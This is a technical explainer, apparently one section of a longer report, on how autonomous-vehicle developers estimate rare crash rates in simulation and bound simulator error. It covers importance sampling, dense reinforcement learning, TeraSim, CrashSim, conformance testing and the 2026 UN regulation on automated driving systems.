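P is the probability of a crash in one run, and N is the number of runs. For a one-in-a-million crash and an error of 10%:

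- N = (1 − P)/(P × 0.1²) ≈ 100,000,000

These runs would contain about 100 crashes, and that count would typically vary by about 10 through chance. If each run lasts a minute and a company simulates 1,000 at once in real time, the test takes 69 days.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes crashes more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives:

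- P = sum of p(x) over all scenarios that end in a crash
- P = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] over the same scenarios
- estimate of P = (1/N) × sum of the weights p(x)/q(x) of the runs that crashed

In the last step, the developer draws N scenarios from the altered traffic, where scenario x has probability q(x). A crash that the altered traffic makes 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth as much. The method works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that could end in a crash.

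Suppose a robotaxi is hit from behind whenever another car cuts in front of it and the driver behind is distracted. In ordinary traffic, each of these happens independently in one run out of 1,000, so both happen in one run out of a million. The developer alters the traffic so that a car cuts in during half of all runs and the driver behind is distracted in a fifth of them. The robotaxi then crashes in 10% of runs, and every crash has the same weight:

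- weight = (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.2) = 0.00001
- estimate, if 90 of 900 runs crash = 90 × 0.00001/900 = one in a million
- relative error = √(0.9/(900 × 0.1)) = 10%

The developer needs 900 runs instead of 100 million. In practice, weights vary from crash to crash, which increases the error. A scenario's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it, so small changes compound. If the altered traffic makes each of 100 decisions 5% less likely than in ordinary traffic, the weight is about 170, and if it makes each 5% more likely, the weight is less than 0.01.

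### How an estimate can be precise and half the truth

Now suppose that being hit from behind accounts for only half of the one-in-a-million risk. The other half comes from hitting pedestrians who cross in the dark. The developer didn't think of this, and the altered traffic produces such a crash only once in a million runs. The 900 runs will almost certainly contain only rear-end crashes, each with a weight of 0.000005:

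- estimate = 90 × 0.000005/900 = one in two million
- stated relative error = 10%

The estimate is half the true rate, and there is no sign of this error in the results. Developers often check whether a few large weights dominate the estimate, but that check would miss the error here because the observed weights are all equal.

About one test campaign in 1,100 would include a pedestrian crash. That crash would have a weight of 0.5 and would push the estimate to more than 500 times the true rate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over a huge number of campaigns is correct, but a developer who runs only one campaign will usually get an estimate of half the true rate.

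Kruse and colleagues warn that importance sampling can miss less likely kinds of failure and so bias the estimate. Yang and colleagues call this problem "under-coverage" and note that pushing a model hard towards a rare event can concentrate the search on the few examples that are easiest to find.

### Reaching the crash in stages

Engineers rarely know in advance how to alter the traffic so that every kind of crash becomes common. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find suitable changes automatically. The method simulates a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous ones, and adjusts the traffic to produce more runs like them. It repeats this until crashes are common, then uses the weights to calculate their probability in the original traffic. On a highway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times as fast as plain simulation, compared with the 110,000-fold saving in the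 ideal example.

Another approach divides a rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose one run in ten comes close to a crash, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on through six stages, the last of which is a crash. The probability of a crash is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If the runs in every stage were independent, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, would be enough for a 10% error.

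Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces these sharp cut-offs with a gradual shift from ordinary traffic to crashes. Each stage gives more probability to dangerous scenarios than the one before. Let g₀ and g₁ be the unscaled probabilities that two neighbouring stages give to a scenario, and Z₀ and Z₁ their totals over all scenarios. One form of bridge sampling estimates the ratio of those totals from samples of both stages:

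- Z₁/Z₀ = [average of √(g₁/g₀) in the earlier stage] / [average of √(g₀/g₁) in the later stage]

Multiplying the ratios for all stages gives the probability of a crash. The estimate is unreliable if neighbouring stages have few scenarios in common. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a normalizing flow, a neural network whose calculations can be reversed, to transform the scenarios so that the stages overlap more. Kruse and colleagues later used a normalizing flow for importance sampling itself, because different kinds of failure can be easier to reach in the transformed space. They tested their method on simulations that included a racing car and an F-16 fighter jet.

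All these methods need a measure of how close a run came to a crash, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. They work well when danger builds up gradually. Like extrapolation from near misses, they can fail when the software never detects a pedestrian, because the early stages may discard the runs that would have led to the crash.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to alter the traffic. Simulated drivers behave normally except at a few selected moments, when the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Because few decisions change, the weights that correct the probability estimate for those changes stay manageable.

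Feng and colleagues removed moments unrelated to crashes from the training data to reduce the training noise that Liu and Feng's theorem describes. In a preliminary test where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining time steps learned the task, while one trained on all the data did not.

To measure crash rates, the network needs a different goal, because causing as many crashes as possible can produce a poor estimate. The variance of a single run's contribution to the estimate is:

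- variance = average of (weight² for a crash, 0 otherwise) − P²

P is fixed, so the network can reduce the variance only by keeping the squared weights small. Training therefore penalises it for crashes with large weights, which are still too rare in the altered traffic.

The table shows how many tests the team needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
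|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to simulated traffic. The comparison for these track tests relies on a calculation, because nobody drove 25 million laps.

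For the short highway, the team checked its method against 234 million simulated runs in ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 per 10 million, so those runs contained about 37 crashes. The method's estimate agreed with the rate from the ordinary runs. But a kind of crash making up 5% of the total would have appeared only about twice in those runs, so the check could not rule out that the altered traffic had missed a less common kind of crash.

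One version of the method trained the network on traffic that the network was also altering. Crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate policy that never changed.

The study varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. It did not include weather, fallen cargo or other conditions that produce many long-tail cases.

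### TeraSim

TeraSim is an open simulator that applies this approach to a wider range of dangers, including pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones. An engineer defines each danger by what triggers it, what happens next and how likely it is. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car travelling at least 5 m/s slower might fail to brake. TeraSim uses real crash statistics to set how often these events occur, and dense reinforcement learning to make them more frequent during a test.

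In one test, a simulated car cut in front of a car running Autoware. Autoware braked to a stop, then pulled away very slowly after the other car had gone, and a driver behind hit it. Each event is rare by itself, and a test built only around the cut-in might have ended when Autoware stopped safely. The driver behind was mainly responsible, but Autoware could have reduced the risk by moving off sooner.

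Sun and colleagues also estimated a crash rate for Autoware's planning software from about 6,000 runs. It crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles. They compare this with 1.86 crashes per million miles for human drivers, which makes Autoware's rate more than 2,000 times as high. The human figure is close to Kalra and Paddock's rate for reported crashes, so the ratio may be too high if the simulator also counts minor contacts that people wouldn't report. The ratio could also be too low, because Autoware received perfect information about its surroundings, which rules out crashes caused by perception errors. The result is strong evidence that this planner performs poorly in the simulator, but the exact ratio is much less certain.

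### Guarantees that cover unseen crashes

The error reported for an ordinary importance-sampling estimate reflects only the crashes that happened in the test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the crash probability that also allows for crashes the test missed. A share α of the runs are drawn from altered conditions and the rest from ordinary ones. Each scenario's sampling probability is then at least 1 − α times its ordinary probability, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when half the runs are ordinary.

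With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than:

- Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term does not depend on which failures the test found, so it protects against failures the test missed.

This protection makes the bound much looser. In the example with the missing pedestrian crashes, suppose half of the 900 runs use ordinary traffic. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.019. The guaranteed upper limit on the rate is therefore about 2%, even though the same runs seemed to measure a rate of one in two million to within 10%.

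The next table shows roughly how many runs a developer needs to establish an upper limit on the crash rate at 95% confidence if the true rate is one in a million. It assumes that the altered traffic samples every kind of crash well.

| Upper limit to prove | Plain simulation | Importance sampling, half the runs ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 6 million | 17 million |
| 1.1 in a million | 300 million | 172 million |

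Plain simulation needs fewer runs than importance sampling for the looser limit. Importance sampling needs fewer for the tighter limit, but it cuts the number by less than half. Most of the saving from importance sampling therefore depends on the assumption that the altered traffic includes every important kind of crash.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on failures that were much more common. In one simulation, a car had to brake to avoid the car ahead, and it failed in about 0.8% of cases. The importance-sampling limit approached the true rate faster than the standard one. In the other, a drone failed in 1.37% of cases. After a million runs, the importance-sampling limit was 1.38% and the standard one was 1.43%. The importance-sampling limit held even though the altered conditions had missed some of the failures, as the method is designed to allow.

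### CrashSim and the mix of real crashes

Simulated crashes can also develop unrealistically. Some generators make the other driver steer at the robotaxi and keep accelerating, while real drivers usually notice the danger and brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which is designed to reproduce real crashes more closely. CrashSim uses a model that interprets images and text to select a plausible conflict in an ordinary traffic scene. It then finds a similar crash in a library of real ones and uses that crash's timing and movements to guide a diffusion model that generates the traffic.

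The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the crash library. CrashSim's drivers still react less than real ones, but the library closes about half of the gap. The mix of crash types was close to reality. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to move to another broad category to match the real proportions, compared with 28% without the model that interprets the scene.

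Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. The best and worst planners' scores differed by only 0.08 on a normalised scale in ordinary nuScenes traffic, but by 0.58 on nuCrash. Learned planners mostly had more severe collisions, while rule-based ones tended to swerve unstably or fail to finish the route.

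These results help developers compare planners and find weaknesses, but they don't give a crash rate per mile. CrashSim matches the proportions of different crashes among human drivers without calculating how likely each scene is in ordinary traffic. Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers', so a test set based on human crashes may contain too few of the situations that robotaxis handle worst.

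### Training on crashes and near misses

Developers can also train planners on the dangerous scenarios they find. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner with 1,121 of their scenarios and tested it on different ones. Its failure rate was 34.0%, compared with 36.8% after retraining on its original data alone. Adding the same traffic scenes without the danger raised the rate to 40.5%, so the improvement came from the dangerous events and the safe responses to them.

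The response that the planner learned to imitate mattered more. When the team changed the example responses so that the car kept at least 1.5 seconds behind the other vehicle, the failure rate fell to 26.7%. With a simpler scenario generator and a similar following distance, it was 21.7%. Both planners drove more cautiously and covered about 4% less distance in versions of the scenes without the danger. A developer who looks only at the failure rate could mistake slower driving for better handling of emergencies.

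University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports a larger gain from training on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses happen about 1,000 times as often as crashes in simulated tests, and they give the planner examples of manoeuvres that avoided a crash. The approach improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's Mcity track.

That percentage depends on how safe the vehicle was to begin with. If a planner crashed as often as Autoware did in TeraSim, a 90% reduction would still leave it crashing more than 200 times as often as a human driver. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a planner to handle one danger can cause failures elsewhere. A developer therefore has to search for new failures after each round of training, because passing the old tests shows only that the planner can handle the dangers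 already found.

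## How far can a simulator be wrong about the real failure rate?

More runs give a more precise estimate of the crash rate in the simulated world, but not necessarily on real roads. If no simulated driver ever looks at a phone, the estimate will leave out crashes caused by phone use, no matter how many runs there are. Simulators can also make a planner look worse than it is. Hallgarten and colleagues found that more than half of the planner PDM-Closed's low scores in ordinary traffic came from simulator faults. To draw conclusions about real roads, a developer needs a bound on the difference between the simulated crash rate and the real one.

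### When errors add up

A simulator moves traffic forward in short steps, often a tenth of a second each. At each step it draws the next movement of every road user at random, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. Real traffic has such probabilities too, though nobody knows them exactly. Total variation distance measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

- total variation distance = the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event

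If the total variation distance between the distributions of complete simulated and real runs is D, the simulated and real crash probabilities can't differ by more than D.

The next step is to get D from the error in a single step. Imagine a simulated run and a real one side by side, with the same history so far. If the total variation distance for one step is ε, it is always possible to pair the random draws so that the next step matches with probability 1 − ε. Two runs that match at every step end the same way. The chance that they separate somewhere in T steps is at most ε added up T times, so:

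- |real crash probability − simulated crash probability| ≤ D ≤ T × ε

With 100 steps and an error of 0.0001 in each, the bound is 0.01. If the simulated crash rate is one in a million, the real rate could be anything from zero to about 1%, which is 10,000 times the simulated rate.

A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because the simulator's error can come close to it. Suppose real drivers have a lapse with probability 0.0001 per step, every lapse causes a crash and nothing else does, and the simulator leaves lapses out. The simulated crash rate is then zero, while the real rate over 100 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%.

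The error per step would have to be one in 100 million for the bound to shrink to one in a million. By the zero-failure bound, the developer would need about 300 million independent recorded steps to show that behaviour missing from the simulator is that rare. They would still have to check the probabilities of everything the simulator includes.

### When errors multiply

The additive bound treats an error in a common movement and an error in a rare one alike. A different assumption gives a bound that scales with the crash rate. Suppose the real probability of any next step is never more than 1.05 times the simulated one, whatever came before. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so:

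- real probability of a run ≤ 1.05¹⁰⁰ × its simulated probability
- adding up all the runs that end in a crash: real crash rate ≤ 1.05¹⁰⁰ × simulated crash rate ≈ 130 × simulated crash rate

If the simulated failure rate is one in a million, the real rate could then be one in 7,600. The possible gap is much larger for longer runs, as the next table shows for steps of a tenth of a second.

| Largest understatement per step | Real rate after 10 seconds, at most | Real rate after 1 minute, at most |
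|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 × simulated | 1.8 × simulated |
| 1% | 2.7 × simulated | 390 × simulated |
| 5% | 130 × simulated | 5 trillion × simulated |

In ordinary driving, a simulator overstates the probability of some steps and understates that of others, so the errors partly cancel. They are less likely to cancel in a crash, because a crash often takes several unusual movements in a row, and a model fitted to ordinary traffic tends to understate the probability of each one.

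The multiplicative bound also fails completely if people ever do something to which the simulator gives zero probability, because no multiple of zero is large enough. Combining the two bounds fixes this. Let η be the largest understatement for most behaviour, and let ε now be the chance per step of behaviour that the simulator omits or understates by more than that:

- real crash rate ≤ (1 + η)ᵀ × simulated crash rate + T × ε

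If η is 1%, ε is one in 100 million and there are 100 steps, a simulated failure rate of one in a million means the real rate is at most 3.7 in a million. That bound would be useful, but ε mostly consists of behaviour that nobody has recorded.

A simulator can match the averages and still fail these conditions. Suppose drivers look away from the road 1% of the time, for two seconds (20 steps) at a time. A simulator that makes each driver inattentive in a random 1% of steps matches that average. But once a real driver has looked away, the chance that the next step is also inattentive is about 95%, while in the simulator it is still 1%. The simulator therefore gives a two-second glance away a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

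### Matching real crash rates

Since nobody can measure the error of every step, developers often compare the results with road data. Yan and colleagues did this in 2023 with NeuralNDE, a neural network that simulates traffic. Sun and colleagues say it can generate realistic crashes and near misses. When the network produces a crash, the simulator keeps it only with a set probability and otherwise substitutes a safe movement. If the network produces a crash in one run out of 1,000, but real traffic has one in a million, keeping one crash in 1,000 makes the simulated crash rate match the real one.

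The tuning guarantees that the total is right, so a correct total is not evidence that the simulator is realistic. Better evidence comes from statistics not used in the tuning, such as how closely drivers pass each other or how often they crash at a different junction.

TeraSim also matches the mix of crashes, because it sets the frequency of each kind of danger from crash statistics. The mix matters because robotaxis avoid some human crashes much better than others. Waymo's cars had 52% as many rear-end injury crashes as expected of human drivers, but only 3.7% as many crashes with other vehicles at junctions. If two simulators had the same human crash rate, but all the crashes were rear-end crashes in the first and junction crashes between vehicles in the second, a robotaxi with Waymo's record would crash 14 times as often in the first.

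Crash records limit how well this can work. If a junction has had ten crashes of one type, the long-run average could be from about 5 to 18. Near misses provide more data but predict crashes imperfectly. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a test of two measures of danger on a large American driving study, presented by the European Commission in October 2026. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the car ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%.

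Matching rates in this way assumes that kinds of crash missing from the records add almost nothing to the risk. Because nearly all the records involve human drivers, it also assumes that people will behave around robotaxis as they do around human drivers.

### The shifted power law

A driver model fitted to everyday traffic would not need tuning to crash data if it also gave the right probability for rare behaviour. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) say they know of few simulators whose crash rates are even the right order of magnitude without such tuning. They also criticise an earlier simulator for needing a correction that spanned several orders of magnitude to produce plausible rates. They blame the bell curve that many models use for variations in driving, which makes extreme movements almost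 impossible.

Their alternative starts with a neural network that looks at recent movements and predicts a vehicle's next acceleration, along with a standard deviation for that prediction. They divide each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and fit a curve to the results:

- probability of an error larger than s standard deviations = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

The number a sets the scale, and k, which is negative, sets how slowly the tail shrinks. The team fitted the curve to recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles from three continents. On average, errors beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. The shifted power law was close, with errors on average 0.88 times as common as it implied.

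Much of that huge gap comes from the width of the bell curve and not its shape. The comparison uses a standard deviation of 1, which is right only if the network's own estimates of spread are right. No distribution with a standard deviation of 1 can have more than 4% of its values beyond five, yet the fitted law for one dataset puts 21% there. The network was evidently far too confident. For the Waymo recordings, where a is 4.111 and k is −0.230, the fitted law has a standard deviation of about 2.1. Widening the bell curve to match gives a fairer comparison:

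| Error larger than | Original bell curve | Widened bell curve | Shifted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 63 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | practically never | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 20 | practically never | practically never | 1 in 2,200 |

At five predicted standard deviations, a bell curve of the right width is off by only a factor of two. Further out, the difference in shape is very large, so Chen and colleagues' main point still holds.

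Their fits have an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but R² measures agreement only with recorded behaviour. The fitted values also vary from place to place. At two locations on German motorways, the law gives probabilities for an error beyond 20 that differ by a factor of 15, so a developer can't simply use the numbers from one road on another.

The law also sets no upper limit on the size of an error. With the Waymo values and a predicted standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², one step in a million would have an error of more than 19 m/s², over twice the acceleration tyres can deliver. A simulator has to cut off the tail at some value, and the crash rate may depend on that value.

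Chen and colleagues report that a simulator using the law produced crash rates consistent with real statistics without any later correction. This is better evidence than a rate tuned to match, although the total can be right even if the mix of crashes is wrong. For behaviour never recorded, the method assumes that the curve continues past the last data point. It also assumes that the curve has the same shape in every situation once the errors are scaled, so a driver facing an emergency differs from one in light traffic only in the prediction and its spread. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, it will miss lapses that last many steps, such as a two-second glance at a phone, however heavy the tail.

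### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether a model allows for everything people have been seen to do, so the developer does not need to assign probabilities to individual movements. The software takes the starting state of each recorded encounter, calculates the model's reachable set at each later moment, and checks whether the real road user stayed inside it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the model allows it to brake at up to 6 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second it should have covered between 17 and 21 metres. If a recording shows the driver braking at 8 m/s² and covering only 16 metres, the model fails the test and the engineer has to widen its limits.

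If the finished model then passes on n new, independent encounters, the zero-failure bound applies:

- probability that the next encounter leaves the predicted set ≤ 3/n, at 95% confidence

A planner that is provably safe against everything in the set can therefore crash in at most 3/n of encounters. With a million new encounters, that limit is three in a million, far lower than either step-by-step bound could realistically achieve. Recordings the engineer used to widen the model don't count towards n, because the model now contains them by design.

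A model that allows almost any movement passes the conformance test easily, but a planner that prepares for all those movements will freeze. Lützow and colleagues address this by looking for the smallest sets that contain the recordings. Conformance also does not measure how likely the movements inside the set are, so it can support a guarantee but not an estimate of the crash rate.

Here the assumption about unrecorded behaviour is explicit. The behaviour can be arbitrarily extreme, but its total probability must be below 3/n. This limit holds only where traffic resembles the recorded traffic, so a million encounters in Phoenix do not establish it for a snowstorm in Boston.

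### The worst traffic model close to the data

To make a distributionally robust estimate, the developer assumes that the traffic model is wrong, considers every model within a set distance of the one fitted to data, and reports the highest crash rate among them. This rate depends heavily on how the developer measures distance.

If the distance is total variation, the worst case is the simulated rate plus the allowed distance, which is the additive bound again. Another common choice is relative entropy, which measures how surprising the real data would look to someone who believed the model. For a rare crash with simulated probability p and an allowed distance ρ, the worst case is approximately r times the simulated rate, where:

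- r ln r − r + 1 = ρ/p

If p and ρ are both one in a million, r is 2.7. If p stays the same but ρ is 0.01, r is about 1,600. A distance of 0.01 is small, equivalent to shifting a bell curve sideways by a seventh of its standard deviation. To get a useful answer, the developer needs a traffic model whose distance from real traffic is no more than about p, the crash probability.

Relative entropy also becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that actually happens. An estimate based on it therefore assumes that the model gives some probability to everything people will do.

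Wasserstein distance doesn't need that assumption. It measures how far, on average, the recorded outcomes would have to move to become the real ones, so it allows for outcomes that nobody has seen. Suppose the robotaxi kept a clearance of at least 1 metre in every recorded run. If the real outcomes could differ from the recordings by an average of 1 centimetre, then in the worst case 1% of runs would move a full metre and become crashes. Guaranteeing at most one crash in a million runs would require an average difference of no more than a thousandth of a millimetre.

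A developer can calculate part of the Wasserstein distance from the amount of data, since a larger sample is usually closer to the traffic it came from. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe each scene. With ten quantities, halving this part of the distance generally takes about 1,000 times as much data. The developer has to judge how much distance to add for changes that have not happened yet, such as new road layouts or different driving habits. The estimate accounts for unrecorded behaviour only to the extent that this judgement is right.

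### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. The rules come in two identical sets, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because they fall under separate treaties with different members. The UN working party's secretary expects them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

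These criteria are mostly about documentation. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London says the draft that went to the vote required manufacturers to document what each simulator is suitable for, its limitations, its assumptions and its sources of uncertainty. They also had to estimate numerical errors and explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The draft called for quality in proportion to the risk but set no threshold for accuracy. London, who works for the simulator company rFpro, suggests that regulators avoided a threshold because simulation quality is so hard to measure.

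The regulation also covers which situations a manufacturer tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check that virtual, track and road tests together give enough coverage to support the manufacturer's safety claims. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its coverage of the operational design domain was reasonable. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has reason to stress this requirement. A manufacturer can meet a target for the situations it has listed without having any evidence about situations missing from the list.

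Authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would allow some of those tests to be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulator can do. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, its tests will repeat any error in the traffic model.

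Comparing simulated runs with physical ones is the most direct check, but it can't establish a very low crash rate. Suppose a manufacturer repeats 1,000 simulated runs on a test track and gets the same outcome every time. Even if those runs were a random sample of real driving, up to 0.3% of further runs could end differently, at 95% confidence. The real crash rate could then exceed the simulated one by as much as 3,000 crashes per million runs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that UN guidelines recommend such comparisons and ask manufacturers to justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they compared. It concludes that this approach supports a limited assessment but does not establish that a car's perception is robust.

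*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the European Union's credibility rules for virtual testing general and qualitative. It also criticizes five approaches to credibility, including the EU's, for assessing models one at a time, even though a driving simulator combines many models.

A simulator can miss a crash when two errors combine, even if each is acceptable alone. Suppose a simulated robotaxi travelling at 14 m/s stops with 10 metres to spare. If the sensor model omits a half-second delay in heavy rain, the real car needs 7 more metres to stop. If the tyre model uses a braking rate of 8 m/s² when the wet road allows only 5, the real car needs another 7.4 metres. Either error alone would leave room to stop, but together they add 14.4 metres and the real car crashes.

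Regulators were still working on these provisions in late 2026. In October the European Commission gave the UN group an overview of testing and credibility issues for a second phase of the rules, including some the first version had not addressed. A British paper for the same meeting found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.

The UN vote doesn't change American law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt them. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on advanced testing methods, and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.
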